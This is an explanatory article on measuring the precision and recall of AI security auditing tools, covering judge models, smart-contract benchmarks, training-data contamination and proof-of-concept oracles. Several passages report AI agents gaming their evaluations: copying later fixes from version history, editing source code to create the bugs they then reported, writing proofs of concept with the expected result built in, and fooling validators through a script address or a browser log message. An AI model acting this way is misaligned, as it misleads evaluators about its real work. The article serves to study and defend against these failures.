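Evaluators increasingly have another model do this reading. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether findings matched known vulnerabilities and agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50. Deciding whether an unlisted finding is real is harder. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex for this, and its labels were right for 94% of the 621 warnings checked by hand.

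A judge that is right 94% of the time may not be accurate enough if real faults are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 findings are real and the judge is 94% accurate on both real and false findings. It accepts 94 of the real ones and 54 of the 900 false ones, so measured precision is 148/1,000, or about 15%, when the true figure is 10%. When a finding that is missing from the answer key turns out to be real, the evaluator should add it to the key and rescore every tool, including those tested earlier. Otherwise the tool whose report prompted the check gains an advantage.

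### Amazon's Deception Benchmark

Asking a model whether each sample is vulnerable or safe avoids the matching problem. Amazon's Deception Benchmark works this way, with safe samples meant to look dangerous. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, it has 14,822 samples in 16 languages, but only 9,695 count towards the score. In 6,988 of these, the vulnerable and safe variants differ by a subtle fix. The other 2,707 combine the same code with different surroundings, such as a network rule that blocks the attack.

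AWS generated the test samples, tried them on leading models and discarded the ones that the models easily got right. Several independent reviewers then examined each label without seeing the original reasoning, and people settled the hardest disputes. AWS moved samples that stayed in dispute to the unscored pool and never replaced their labels. A final human check of 100 random samples found no errors, which is reassuring but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

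AWS tested 12 models with a direct prompt and with one that asked for a proof of exploit. The precision figures below are calculated from AWS's error rates and the share of samples that were vulnerable, which its accuracy figures imply was about 52%.

| Model and prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerabilities missed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 71% |
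| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 88% |
| Mistral Large, direct | 99.0% | 0.0% | 52% |
| Mistral Large, proof of exploit | 49.3% | 20.6% | 63% |

With the direct prompt, precision ranged from 52% to 71% across the 12 models. Mistral Large labeled nearly everything vulnerable, so its precision is just the base rate. Asking for an exploit made every model more precise, but the models then missed 7–44% of the vulnerabilities.

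Precision on ordinary code could be higher or lower than these figures. Real faults are much rarer there than one in two, which would lower precision. But most sound code doesn't look dangerous, and AWS kept the samples that models found difficult, so the false alarm rates here are probably far higher than in normal use.

The models also had only one attempt and no tools. AWS argues that more attempts wouldn't give a model understanding it lacks. Xiong and Zhang's results suggest that access to the rest of the code can make a large difference. On scanner alerts from C and C++ projects that were newer than the model's training data, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 36.4% of the false positives when it had only a prompt and 95.5% when it could explore the repository.

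### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification can provide much stronger negatives than a human reviewer. It involves writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, then running a small program called a proof checker, which accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

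Formal verification has been too expensive for most software, but Kleppmann expects AI to change that. A proof might show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one type of processor can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Within those limits, a finding that alleges such a crash is wrong and needs no triage. A finding could still be right if it concerns larger inputs, several threads, another type of processor, a function that the test program never calls, or a different class of fault. For example, curl's mistake with names beginning with a dot was a logic error, which a proof about memory errors would not have ruled out.

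People also have to check that the proof is about the right property. During a verification project at the cryptography company Succinct, a mistake in the trusted base (the part the proof takes for granted) made one theorem weaker than intended. A proof checker can't catch a mistake like this, because the weaker theorem is also true. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the model proved the stronger version anyway.

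Verified code has no faults of the kind its proof rules out, so an evaluator can use it alone to measure only the false alarm rate. The evaluator could also plant memory errors in copies of a verified library and mix them with the originals. Within the limits of the proof, any memory error in a copy would come from the planted change. The answer key would then be complete for memory errors, and the evaluator could choose the base rate.

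## Keeping the answers away from the model

Contamination occurs when a model sees the answers to a test, either in training or during the test itself. It makes a score hard to interpret, because the model could have found a fault either by reading the code or by remembering someone else's report.

Contamination can affect recall and precision differently. Suppose a program has 20 known faults, and a tool that hasn't seen the answers reports 10 of them along with 30 false findings. The table shows three ways in which exposure to the answers could change these results.

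| | Correct | False | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exposure | 10 | 30 | 50% | 25% |
| The model remembers six more faults | 16 | 30 | 80% | 35% |
| The model drops 25 candidates that a remembered report doesn't mention | 10 | 5 | 50% | 67% |
| The developer tunes the tool for recall alone | 14 | 86 | 70% | 14% |

Someone who measured only recall would miss the effect of dropping candidates and would mistake the tuning for an improvement.

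### How the answers get in

Models train on a large share of the public web, including security advisories, audit reports and blog posts about past attacks. Audit reports are especially helpful to a model because they contain plain descriptions of which function is faulty and why. Memorizing a report mainly raises recall, but it can also lower precision if the model flags the fixed version of a program because an earlier version was vulnerable.

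Overlap with the training data doesn't prove that a model benefited. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found that models with extra training in vulnerability detection showed no measurable gain from CVEs that also appeared in that training. In one dataset, the vulnerable functions from all eight confirmed overlaps were only in the test portion, so the models had trained only on safe code from those CVEs. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found no content from the PrimeVul dataset, although companies may also train on private data.

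An agent with web access can look up the answers during the test. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that searches vulnerability databases and public bug reports for each component of its target. This is sensible in real use, but in a test on known faults the search could return the answers. Recall would rise, and so would precision, because the system could check doubtful candidates against the published list. Cutting off the web entirely deprives the agent of documentation it would normally have. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead allowed connections only to an approved list of sites.

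The fix may also be in the program's version history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers deliberately let an agent see the history of bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous code from web content. The agent searched the history for an issue number, opened the original fix and copied it almost line for line. A finding taken from a fix is nearly always right, so taking findings this way raises both recall and precision.

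*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on 300 coding tasks whose test environments still contained later commits. After the researchers removed those commits, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. None of the eight models improved. These were general coding tasks, but the comparison is unusually clean because the tasks stayed the same.

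Planted bugs and teaching examples often contain clues to the answer. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) warns that test sets may use suggestive names for variables, functions and whole programs. A model that reacts to such names will have higher recall, and higher precision too unless the safe examples use similar names.

Less obvious features can also reveal the answer. In some AIxCC challenges, systems had to examine a set of code changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sets with a planted fault had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, while those without one ranged from 3,200 to more than a million. A system could in principle have told them apart by size alone.

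Developers can also fit a tool to a public test set without retraining the model, by adjusting prompts and filters until the score improves. The security company Nethermind tested its auditing tool on EVMbench, a public benchmark for smart contracts, and reported 67% recall. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) discloses that three of the 40 repositories were also in the company's internal benchmark, though this overlap probably makes little difference. But EVMbench's detection test measures only recall, so anyone who tunes on it has a reason to report more findings at the expense of precision.

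### EVMbench

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench on 18 February 2026 to test how well AI agents find, fix and exploit faults in them. At launch it had 120 high-severity vulnerabilities from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find faults and the reports are public. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* says the benchmark also includes tasks from unreleased contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presumably means the same tasks when it describes some as coming from the security audit of Tempo, a blockchain for payments.

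In detect mode, an agent examines a repository and writes a report in a single run, without internet access. A language model then compares the report with each listed vulnerability. It should accept a match only if both describe the same flaw in the same code path and the same fix would work for both. The main score is recall, and a second score adds up the prize money that the auditors earned for the vulnerabilities the agent found.

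In patch mode, the agent must edit the code so that the attack fails and the original tests still pass. In exploit mode, it tries to steal funds from contracts on a private blockchain, and a program replays its transactions to measure how much money moved. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 45 vulnerabilities for patching and 24 for exploitation. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score (45.6%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores for patching (41.5%) and exploitation (72.2%).

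EVMbench has no precision score. OpenAI explains that if an agent reports something the human auditors didn't, there is no reliable way to tell whether it is a new vulnerability or a false positive.

### OpenZeppelin's critique

On 2 March the smart contract security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published a critique of EVMbench that compared the dates of the audits, mostly 2024 and 2025, with the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. The cutoff was May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The models had therefore probably trained on many of the audit reports, and turning off web access during the test couldn't undo that. The benchmark's files contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter them out of future training data, but it doesn't filter out audit reports that were already online.

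This is evidence that the models could have seen the answers, but it doesn't show how much they remembered. OpenZeppelin acknowledged that exposure doesn't necessarily let a model identify a fault immediately.

OpenZeppelin also checked some of the labels. To limit the risk of memorisation, its researchers looked at audits from after August 2025, and they concluded that four "high-severity" vulnerabilities, all in the Tempo tasks, were invalid. One supposedly let an attacker drain a deposit by making a subtraction go below zero, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. Another involved cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the second cancellation fails because the first erases the owner's address.

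If OpenZeppelin is right, a tool that correctly rejected all four would lose 3.3 points of recall (4 out of 120). A precision score based on the same key would count four false findings as correct. Tasks that were relatively safe from contamination turned out to have doubtful labels, perhaps because fewer people had examined those contracts. OpenZeppelin recommended that benchmarks use vulnerabilities that are undisclosed or newer than the cutoff, require a reproducible proof of concept, have a process for disputes, and get experts to review the data before publication. (The company was working on its own AI security tools, so it had an interest in the matter, but anyone can check its technical arguments against the code.)

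OpenAI's page now lists 117 vulnerabilities and a top exploit score of 71.0%, with no explanation for the change. OpenAI removed three vulnerabilities, but OpenZeppelin had disputed four, so the revision may be unrelated to the critique. Later that month, The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) covered a second challenge to EVMbench and included no response from OpenAI or Paradigm.

### The same agents on newer attacks

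Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised that second challenge in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, a project involving the security firm BlockSec. They estimated that about 36 of the 40 repositories dated from before August 2025. They reran EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, software and settings, then tested some of these combinations on 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026. Every model in the test had been released by 19 February. The table shows detection recall for five of the agents.

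| Agent | EVMbench | New attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% (13/20) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% (13/22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% (11/20) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% (9/21) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% (6/20) |

If memorisation had inflated the EVMbench scores, the agents would probably have done worse on the new attacks, but most did better. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the new tasks may have been easier. Each had a single serious flaw that a real attacker had already exploited. The sample is also small, and 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of memorisation.

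By contrast, the best agent scored 61.1% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, but none of the 110 exploit attempts on the new attacks succeeded. Here too the tasks were different, since the new ones required agents to work with a copy of the real blockchain and end up with a profit. Memory might still explain some of the gap, because remembering an audit report could help a model in much the same way as a hint. When EVMbench's developers gave GPT-5.2 hints about which mechanism was faulty, its exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4%.

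In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reran the detection tasks with models from spring 2026 and also measured precision. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 vulnerabilities and reported 274 findings in all, for 65.8% recall and 28.8% precision. Claude Opus 4.8 had 51.7% recall and 20.1% precision. The paper counted every finding outside the answer key as false, so the true precision of both models could be much higher.

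When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 access to 83 sets of auditing instructions from public sources, its recall rose to 80.8% and its precision to 33.1%. Some of this improvement could be another form of contamination, because twelve of the sets contained case studies or collections of past incidents. An evaluator would need to check that none of these came from the benchmark's audits. Newer models also tend to have later training cutoffs, so the rise in recall since February may reflect greater exposure to those audits as well as greater ability.

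### Scores before and after the cutoff

The usual test for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on faults from before and after its training cutoff. Huang and colleagues did this with 541 real attacks on smart contracts, 455 from before 2025 and 86 from 2025 or later. A detection counted only if the agent named both the right function and the right type of fault.

| | Before 2025 | 2025 or later |
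| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detection | 36.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detection | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploitation | 44.9% | 38.8% |

Memory would produce this pattern. In the exploit task, Huang and colleagues told the agents the function and the type of fault from the start, so remembering them gave no advantage. The drop in Opus 4.7's detection score is too large to be chance, although newer attacks may also be harder to spot. The exploit scores come from only 200 cases, so a gap of six points could easily be noise.

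Huang and colleagues' dividing line is also questionable. They assumed that everything from 2025 on came after all the models' cutoffs, but they also tested Opus 4.6, whose cutoff OpenZeppelin gives as May 2025. Counting attacks as new when they may be in a model's training data would probably make the measured effect too small. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides the faults separately for each model, which is safer.

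*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) cautions that when a model performs differently on disclosed and nonpublic tasks, evaluators can't tell how much of the gap comes from disclosure and how much from differences in difficulty. They can reduce this problem by matching old and new faults by type and program size, but they rarely have enough new faults to do this.

A low score on new faults can still be informative. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent using GPT-4.1 had to produce inputs that triggered vulnerabilities in real programs without a description of the vulnerabilities. It succeeded for 5 of 142 that were disclosed after the model's cutoff, so it can't have been remembering the disclosures.

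There is less evidence about precision. Xiong and Zhang tested how well agents reject false alarms. To check for memorisation, they gave three models only the file names of OWASP test programs and asked which were vulnerable. The models were right 49.8–51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They evidently hadn't memorised the labels by file name, but they might still have recognised the code. Claude Sonnet 4's strong result on newer C and C++ projects is less likely to come from memory, because the faults and fixes in those projects came 10–12 months after the model's training cutoff.

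### Defences and their costs

Faults from after the cutoff are the obvious choice, but each new model needs a new set, and waiting for enough faults delays the result. If a developer doesn't publish a reliable cutoff, the evaluator can use the model's release date, as Peng and colleagues did, but this leaves even fewer faults to choose from.

Evaluators can plant new faults at any time. The AIxCC organisers used this method to avoid contamination, and the scored challenges in the final had 63 faults, most of them made by hand and modelled on historical bugs. Making such faults takes a lot of expert work. A model may also recognise the old bug behind the new one, or remember the original code of a well-known program and notice what has changed. To test for genuinely new bugs, the organisers included eight sets of changes with no planted fault.

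Private test sets keep the answers off the web, but outsiders can't check the labels. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since every test sends the code to the company running the model. The evaluator needs an assurance that the company won't train on that code.

Rewriting the code, for example by changing the names, removes superficial clues and makes exact recall harder, but it may not be enough. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on altered versions of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on the originals. Presumably, a model that has seen the original code can also score higher on a rewritten version. Rewriting can also accidentally remove or add a fault, so someone has to check the labels again.

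Cleaning up the version history takes little work by comparison. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* recommends leaving a single commit. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removes only the commits made after the starting version, so the agent can still consult older ones as a human developer would.

Evaluators can also read the transcripts to catch leaks they didn't anticipate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a later fix in the history of Django, a web framework, and reproduced it, including the comments. A second model spotted this when it reviewed the transcript. But a transcript review can't reliably detect answers that a model remembers from training.

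Live targets, meaning software in current use, have no answer key to leak. Lv and colleagues ran their system on five popular AI agents. It proposed 70 routes of attack and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, a success rate of 63%, although some of the failed routes may still be real. Twelve of the vulnerabilities had received CVEs. Recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five programs contain. Somebody also has to check the findings and report them responsibly, and some may already be public.

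### Known bugs in real use

In real use, a bug that somebody has already reported is still a correct finding, though not a new one, and a tool that recognises it from an advisory is working as intended. In a test of whether the tool can find unknown faults, the same lookup would be contamination.

*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts material as a leak only if it is newer than the version under test, concerns the same issue and influenced the answer. Under this rule, reading older commits to find out when a bug appeared is ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the correct fix.

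An auditor can apply the same rule to findings about live software by recording the date of the scan, the version, and the sources the tool consulted. The auditor needs to work out whether the tool looked up a fault, remembered it, or found it independently only for claims about the tool's ability to discover faults.

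## Reproducing a finding

A finding about live software has no answer key, so somebody has to show that the fault exists, usually by running the program and triggering it. A proof of concept helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the finding is a bug, so the evaluator also has to check what the proof of concept does. All 45 of OSS Scanner's findings in curl came with one, and four of those findings still weren't bugs.

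### From a claim to a confirmed effect

The evaluator first builds the version of the program named in the finding, in a fresh, isolated environment with settings that real users would have. The source code must be unmodified. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that scans the company's own code. The system's agents would edit the source to make their exploit work, then report the bug they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs every proof of concept against the original code.

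The proof of concept should have only the access that the alleged attacker would have. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 344 known faults in the Linux kernel and two browser engines. An earlier round of testing ran the Linux proofs of concept with full administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on faults that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but 49 of those proofs of concept failed without administrator rights.

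A finding is reproduced only if its effect occurs in the target and something other than the agent's own account shows it. Dolan-Gavitt's talk about the security company XBOW's bug-hunting agents, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes an agent that seemed to have read a server's password file. A quoting mistake in the agent's command had made it read the password file on its own machine instead.

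The evaluator then runs the same proof of concept on the fixed version, where the effect should disappear. A new finding has no fixed version yet, so the evaluator needs a proposed patch, which Cloudflare's agents must supply with each confirmed finding. A test against a proposed patch is weaker evidence, because a bad patch can suppress the effect without fixing its cause.

Finally, the effect has to come from the claimed cause. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested AI-written proofs of concept for 20 known Java vulnerabilities. Many seemed to work, but some had the expected result written into them or only simulated the vulnerability. It caught these by recording which code ran and checking whether that included the vulnerable part.

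### Kinds of evidence

For memory errors, evaluators can build the program with a detector that stops it at the first invalid memory access. The detector's report often includes the file and line, which helps connect the crash to the alleged cause.

Evaluators can verify a break-in with a planted secret, a long random string put where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got in, since nobody could guess it. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a similar idea for other kinds of access. Its oracle, the procedure that automatically decides whether a proof of concept succeeded, sets a challenge that only somebody with the claimed access could solve, then inspects the system itself.

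Timing can reveal a fault that produces no visible output. If an agent claims that it can pass commands to a database, Dolan-Gavitt's validator requires two requests that should make the database wait for different lengths of time. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response times.

These validators are ordinary code with no AI, but agents still got false findings past them. One validator opened a web address in a browser and checked for a sign that an attacker's script had run on the target site. An agent passed by submitting an address that was itself a script, which ran without involving the site. In another case, the developers had switched off the browser rule that isolates websites from each other, and the agent used this to tamper with the browser's history. A third trick worked because the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence.

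A stricter validator also misses more real faults. Suppose an agent claims it can read any file on a server. According to Dolan-Gavitt, a validator that accepts one well-known system file as proof will let through more false claims, while one that requires a script for fetching any named file will miss more real faults.

### Proofs that prove nothing

Ordinary coding agents judge bug reports poorly when asked to write a proof of concept. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 192 reports about seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Half were true and half were false, and both halves included reports from an AI bug finder and from people. An agent could produce a proof of concept or say that it couldn't.

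Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, produced a proof of concept for 96% of the false reports, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, did so for 85%. Many proofs of concept for the true reports were also invalid. The researchers rejected programs that only imitated the target, needed an unrealistic set-up, or failed for an unrelated reason.

AnyPoC, the researchers' own system, divides the work among several agents. One checks the report's claims against the code and can reject the report at once. Another writes and runs the proof of concept, and may give up. A checker that hasn't seen the second agent's reasoning then works out what a real failure would look like, reruns the proof of concept in a fresh workspace, and judges the result only by what it observes there.

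| | True reports given a proof of concept (of 96) | Of these, valid | False reports given one (of 96) | Share of reports with a proof of concept that were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 94 | 43 | 92 | 51% |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 68 | 62 | 14 | 83% |
| Codex | 87 | 47 | 82 | 51% |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 63 | 61 | 4 | 94% |

Since half the reports were true, 51% means that a proof of concept from an ordinary agent gave almost no information about whether a report was true, while one that passed AnyPoC's checks gave a lot. Most of the improvement came from the initial check of the facts, which was done by reading. On average, AnyPoC rejected 87 false reports, of which the initial check caught 62.5, the agent writing the proof of concept caught 18, and the final checker caught 6.5.

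AnyPoC's extra work roughly doubled the cost per report with Claude Code, from $2.42 to $5.02. Running plain Claude Code twice costs about the same, but it left people with 366 proofs of concept to check, compared with 82 for AnyPoC, and produced valid ones for fewer reports.

The test set favoured AnyPoC somewhat, because 48 of the false reports were ones it had already rejected. Zhao and colleagues then confirmed by hand that these were false. The other 48 came from the projects' bug trackers and are a fairer test. AnyPoC rejected 40 of those with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, so the selection of reports doesn't fully explain its advantage.

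A more serious problem is that usually far fewer than half of reports are true. In the researchers' own bug hunt, about 2,700 reports led to 121 genuine new bugs. If one report in twenty is true and AnyPoC's error rates stay the same, the base-rate formula gives a precision of 20% with Claude Code and 45% with Codex for the reports AnyPoC passes on. People would still have to check those reports, but there would be far fewer of them.

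### Rules or a model as the oracle

SEC-bench Pro tested six AI agents on all 344 faults, for a total of 2,064 runs. The agents were told which source files to examine and what type of fault to look for, and had 90 minutes to trigger it. They actually triggered the fault in 464 runs. Lee and colleagues compared three oracles against those results.

The lenient rule accepts any crash in the vulnerable version. The strict rule also requires the fixed version to finish cleanly. The third oracle is a language model that reads the proof of concept and the output from the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the program. It decides whether the crash matches the target fault.

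| Oracle | Runs credited | Credited wrongly | Real successes missed | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient rule | 581 | 117 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Strict rule | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90% | 56% |
| Language model | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99% | 97% |

The strict rule did worst with the strongest agent, GPT-5.5, missing 56 of the 106 Linux faults that agent triggered. The rule also distorted comparisons between agents. In V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.5 triggered 49 faults and Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 23, but the strict rule counted only 18 and 17.

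The fixed version of a program can fail to finish cleanly even when the proof of concept is valid. The program may exit with a harmless error, or the test machine may run out of memory. In other cases the fix was incomplete, and the proof of concept triggered a closely related bug that developers only removed later. A rule that accepted a clean finish in either the fixed or the latest version still wrongly credited 61 runs, because it didn't check whether the original crash was the right one.

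These figures don't show that a model is always the better oracle, because this one had the location and type of the true fault and detailed reports from memory-error detectors. All 17 of its errors were on Linux. The evidence there was less clear than for the browser engines, where the reports gave an exact file and line.

A model can do much worse with less evidence. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 152 tests to show that Java applications were exposed to faults in the libraries they used. A model then read each test and its log to decide whether the test had triggered the fault, and it was right about 103 tests (68%). Because 84 tests had triggered the fault, accepting every test would have been right 55% of the time.

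### Auditing an oracle by hand

An oracle's mistakes directly affect the precision figure, so somebody has to check a sample of its verdicts. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), for example, uses a fixed test program as its oracle. The benchmark has 199 sets of three innocent-looking programming tasks that together create a vulnerability. After a coding agent has done all three tasks in a set, the test program attacks the resulting application and classifies it as vulnerable or secure.

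Steinberg and Gal took 100 "vulnerable" verdicts, 20 for each of the five most common fault types. They set up each application afresh, reran the attack, and checked by hand that it had done something harmful and hadn't just satisfied the test by accident. They found no errors.

As with AWS's check of 100 samples, this still allows a true error rate of up to about 3%. If the error rate is p, a random sample of 100 contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The test program flagged 1,162 applications as vulnerable, so a 3% error rate would mean that about 35 of them were flagged wrongly.

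The upper limit on the error rate is higher for each fault type alone. With 20 verdicts and no errors, the rate could be as high as 14%. The five types cover only 80 of the 199 task sets. An oracle often needs different checks for different faults, so a good result for one type is weak evidence about another.

The audit also looked only at positive verdicts. Steinberg and Gal argue that the test programs can't systematically miss vulnerabilities, because each one succeeds against a reference version of the vulnerable application. But an agent may write the same fault differently, for instance under another web address, and a fixed attack might then miss it. Checking some of the 583 "secure" verdicts would show how often this happens.

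Lee and colleagues inspected every proof of concept that the model had accepted, as well as the 132 rejected ones that had crashed the vulnerable version. Thirteen of those 132 were valid. They didn't inspect the other 3,354 rejections, which had caused no crash. Skipping these is reasonable for memory errors when a detector is running, but it wouldn't be for permission faults, where a successful attack causes no crash.

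An evaluator can also test the oracle on cases with known answers before using it. The oracle should reject a working proof of concept when run on the fixed version, and a program that only prints the expected error message. It should accept a real fault triggered in an unusual way. Given Dolan-Gavitt's experience, it would also be sensible to let an agent try to cheat.

### Agents that try to disprove findings

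Running code takes a lot of resources, so many developers first have a second agent look for reasons why a finding is wrong. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes a system that Joseph Thacker and a partner known as JD built to hunt for bugs that earn rewards. About 80% of its raw findings were false. After they added an agent that aggressively tried to disprove findings, around 60% were false, so precision roughly doubled from 20% to 40%. If the agent threw out no real findings, it must have removed about five in every eight false ones.

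*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports a smaller improvement in a controlled experiment. An AI agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop 20 times, ten with a model reviewing its findings and ten without. Median precision was 47% with the review and 35% without. Moutesidis fixed the design and statistical tests in advance, so the difference probably didn't come from choosing a convenient analysis. But another model judged which findings were true, and the planned human check had not yet happened.

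The same project also measured how many real findings the reviewer rejected. In 40 more runs, the reviewer kept 93.8% of the candidates that the judging model labeled true. Moutesidis wanted to show that the share was at least 90%, but the sample was too small to rule out 87.5%.

Other projects report only how many candidates their reviewers removed. In *OpenAnt*, 190 of 376 flagged findings remained after a simulated attacker tried to exploit them. At Cloudflare, 12,057 of 20,799 candidates passed validation, which also removed duplicates and set aside some findings for people to reproduce. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), agents tried to refute about 171 candidates and rejected roughly 79%. Such figures are little evidence of precision unless somebody also checks the rejected candidates, because a reviewer that rejected findings at random would also reduce their number.

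In Agarwal's project, ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a reported flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages. Another agent, which started without their reasoning, compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw didn't exist. The reviewers also unanimously rejected a finding in the colour-management library lcms2 that later became CVE-2026-41254.

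Ten agents agreeing is much weaker evidence than ten independent people agreeing, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which, when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Agarwal and Cloudflare therefore both do some of the checking with a model from a different company or family, which should help a little, but only a test would have settled the OpenSSL case.

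An agent can also agree with people often without being good at telling valid reports from invalid ones. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* says that the software company's triage agent matches human decisions on incoming bug reports 85% of the time. At curl in April 2026, about 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, so a program that rejected every report would have been right about 85% of the time. An evaluator should ask for the agent's error rates on valid and invalid reports separately.

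### Real faults that don't reproduce

A reproduction may fail because of a problem with the test. *OpenAnt* tried to reproduce its 190 surviving findings automatically, with a two-minute time limit and 512 MB of memory. It confirmed 144. Of the other 46, only 13 ended as "not reproduced", while 24 were inconclusive, eight failed with an error, and one was blocked.

If every unconfirmed finding counts as false, precision is 144/190, or 76%. If only the 13 count as false, it is 177/190, or 93%. The 144 confirmations are also uncertain, because the model wrote each test and success was judged by the test's own output. The same arrangement produced many empty proofs in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

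Success also depended on the type of fault. *OpenAnt* confirmed 16 of 18 findings about reading or writing files outside the permitted folder, but only 2 of 6 about exhausting a server's resources. Faults that depend on exact timing are even harder to reproduce. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three attempts will all miss it, and a 99% chance of seeing it requires 44 attempts.

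Test sets can hide how hard findings are to reproduce. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate task sets and dropped roughly half. They rejected about 45% of those because the attack didn't work reliably. This filtering makes the benchmark dependable, but it also makes its faults easier to reproduce than the ones an auditor will meet.

Some targets are hard to build. Cloudflare's agents can ask for a tool or environment they lack, and they did so 25,472 times across 128 code repositories. One agent needed a machine running FreeBSD, a less common operating system, to confirm its finding. Without that machine, a failed reproduction isn't evidence about whether the fault is real.

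Logic flaws raise a different difficulty. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, nothing crashes and the program runs as written, so the evaluator has to know who is supposed to see what. Dolan-Gavitt's team placed secrets by hand in private areas, such as other users' profiles, and one of its agents found a way around the access rules of the project-management program Redmine. But this method works only for faults that reveal information, and somebody has to understand the application well enough to choose where to put the secrets. Even if an agent retrieves a secret, the access may be intended, since some home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file.

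### "No proof, no report"

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake. This is reasonable for a company deciding which findings its engineers should review, because raw findings are easy to generate, engineers' time is limited, and a later scan may catch a missed fault. A maintainer overwhelmed by reports from strangers has even more reason to require a proof of concept.

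However, the rule also excludes real findings. AnyPoC failed to confirm 28 of the 96 true reports when run with Claude Code and 33 when run with Codex. The share was higher among true reports from people, at 40–44%, perhaps because AnyPoC had already helped to confirm the true reports from the AI bug finder. The rule also excludes very few false reports if nobody checks the proofs. In the same experiment, accepting any proof of concept from plain Claude Code would have excluded only four of the 96 false reports.

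Cloudflare's practice is less strict than its slogan, because it has a separate category for plausible findings that somebody must reproduce by hand before anyone trusts them.

Counting every finding that the evaluator cannot reproduce as false gives a misleading measure of precision. Suppose two tools each report 50 findings, of which 40 are real. One tool finds mostly memory errors, and the evaluator can reproduce 90% of its real findings. The other finds mostly permission faults, and the evaluator can reproduce half of its real findings. Their measured precision would be 72% and 40%, although both have a true precision of 80%.

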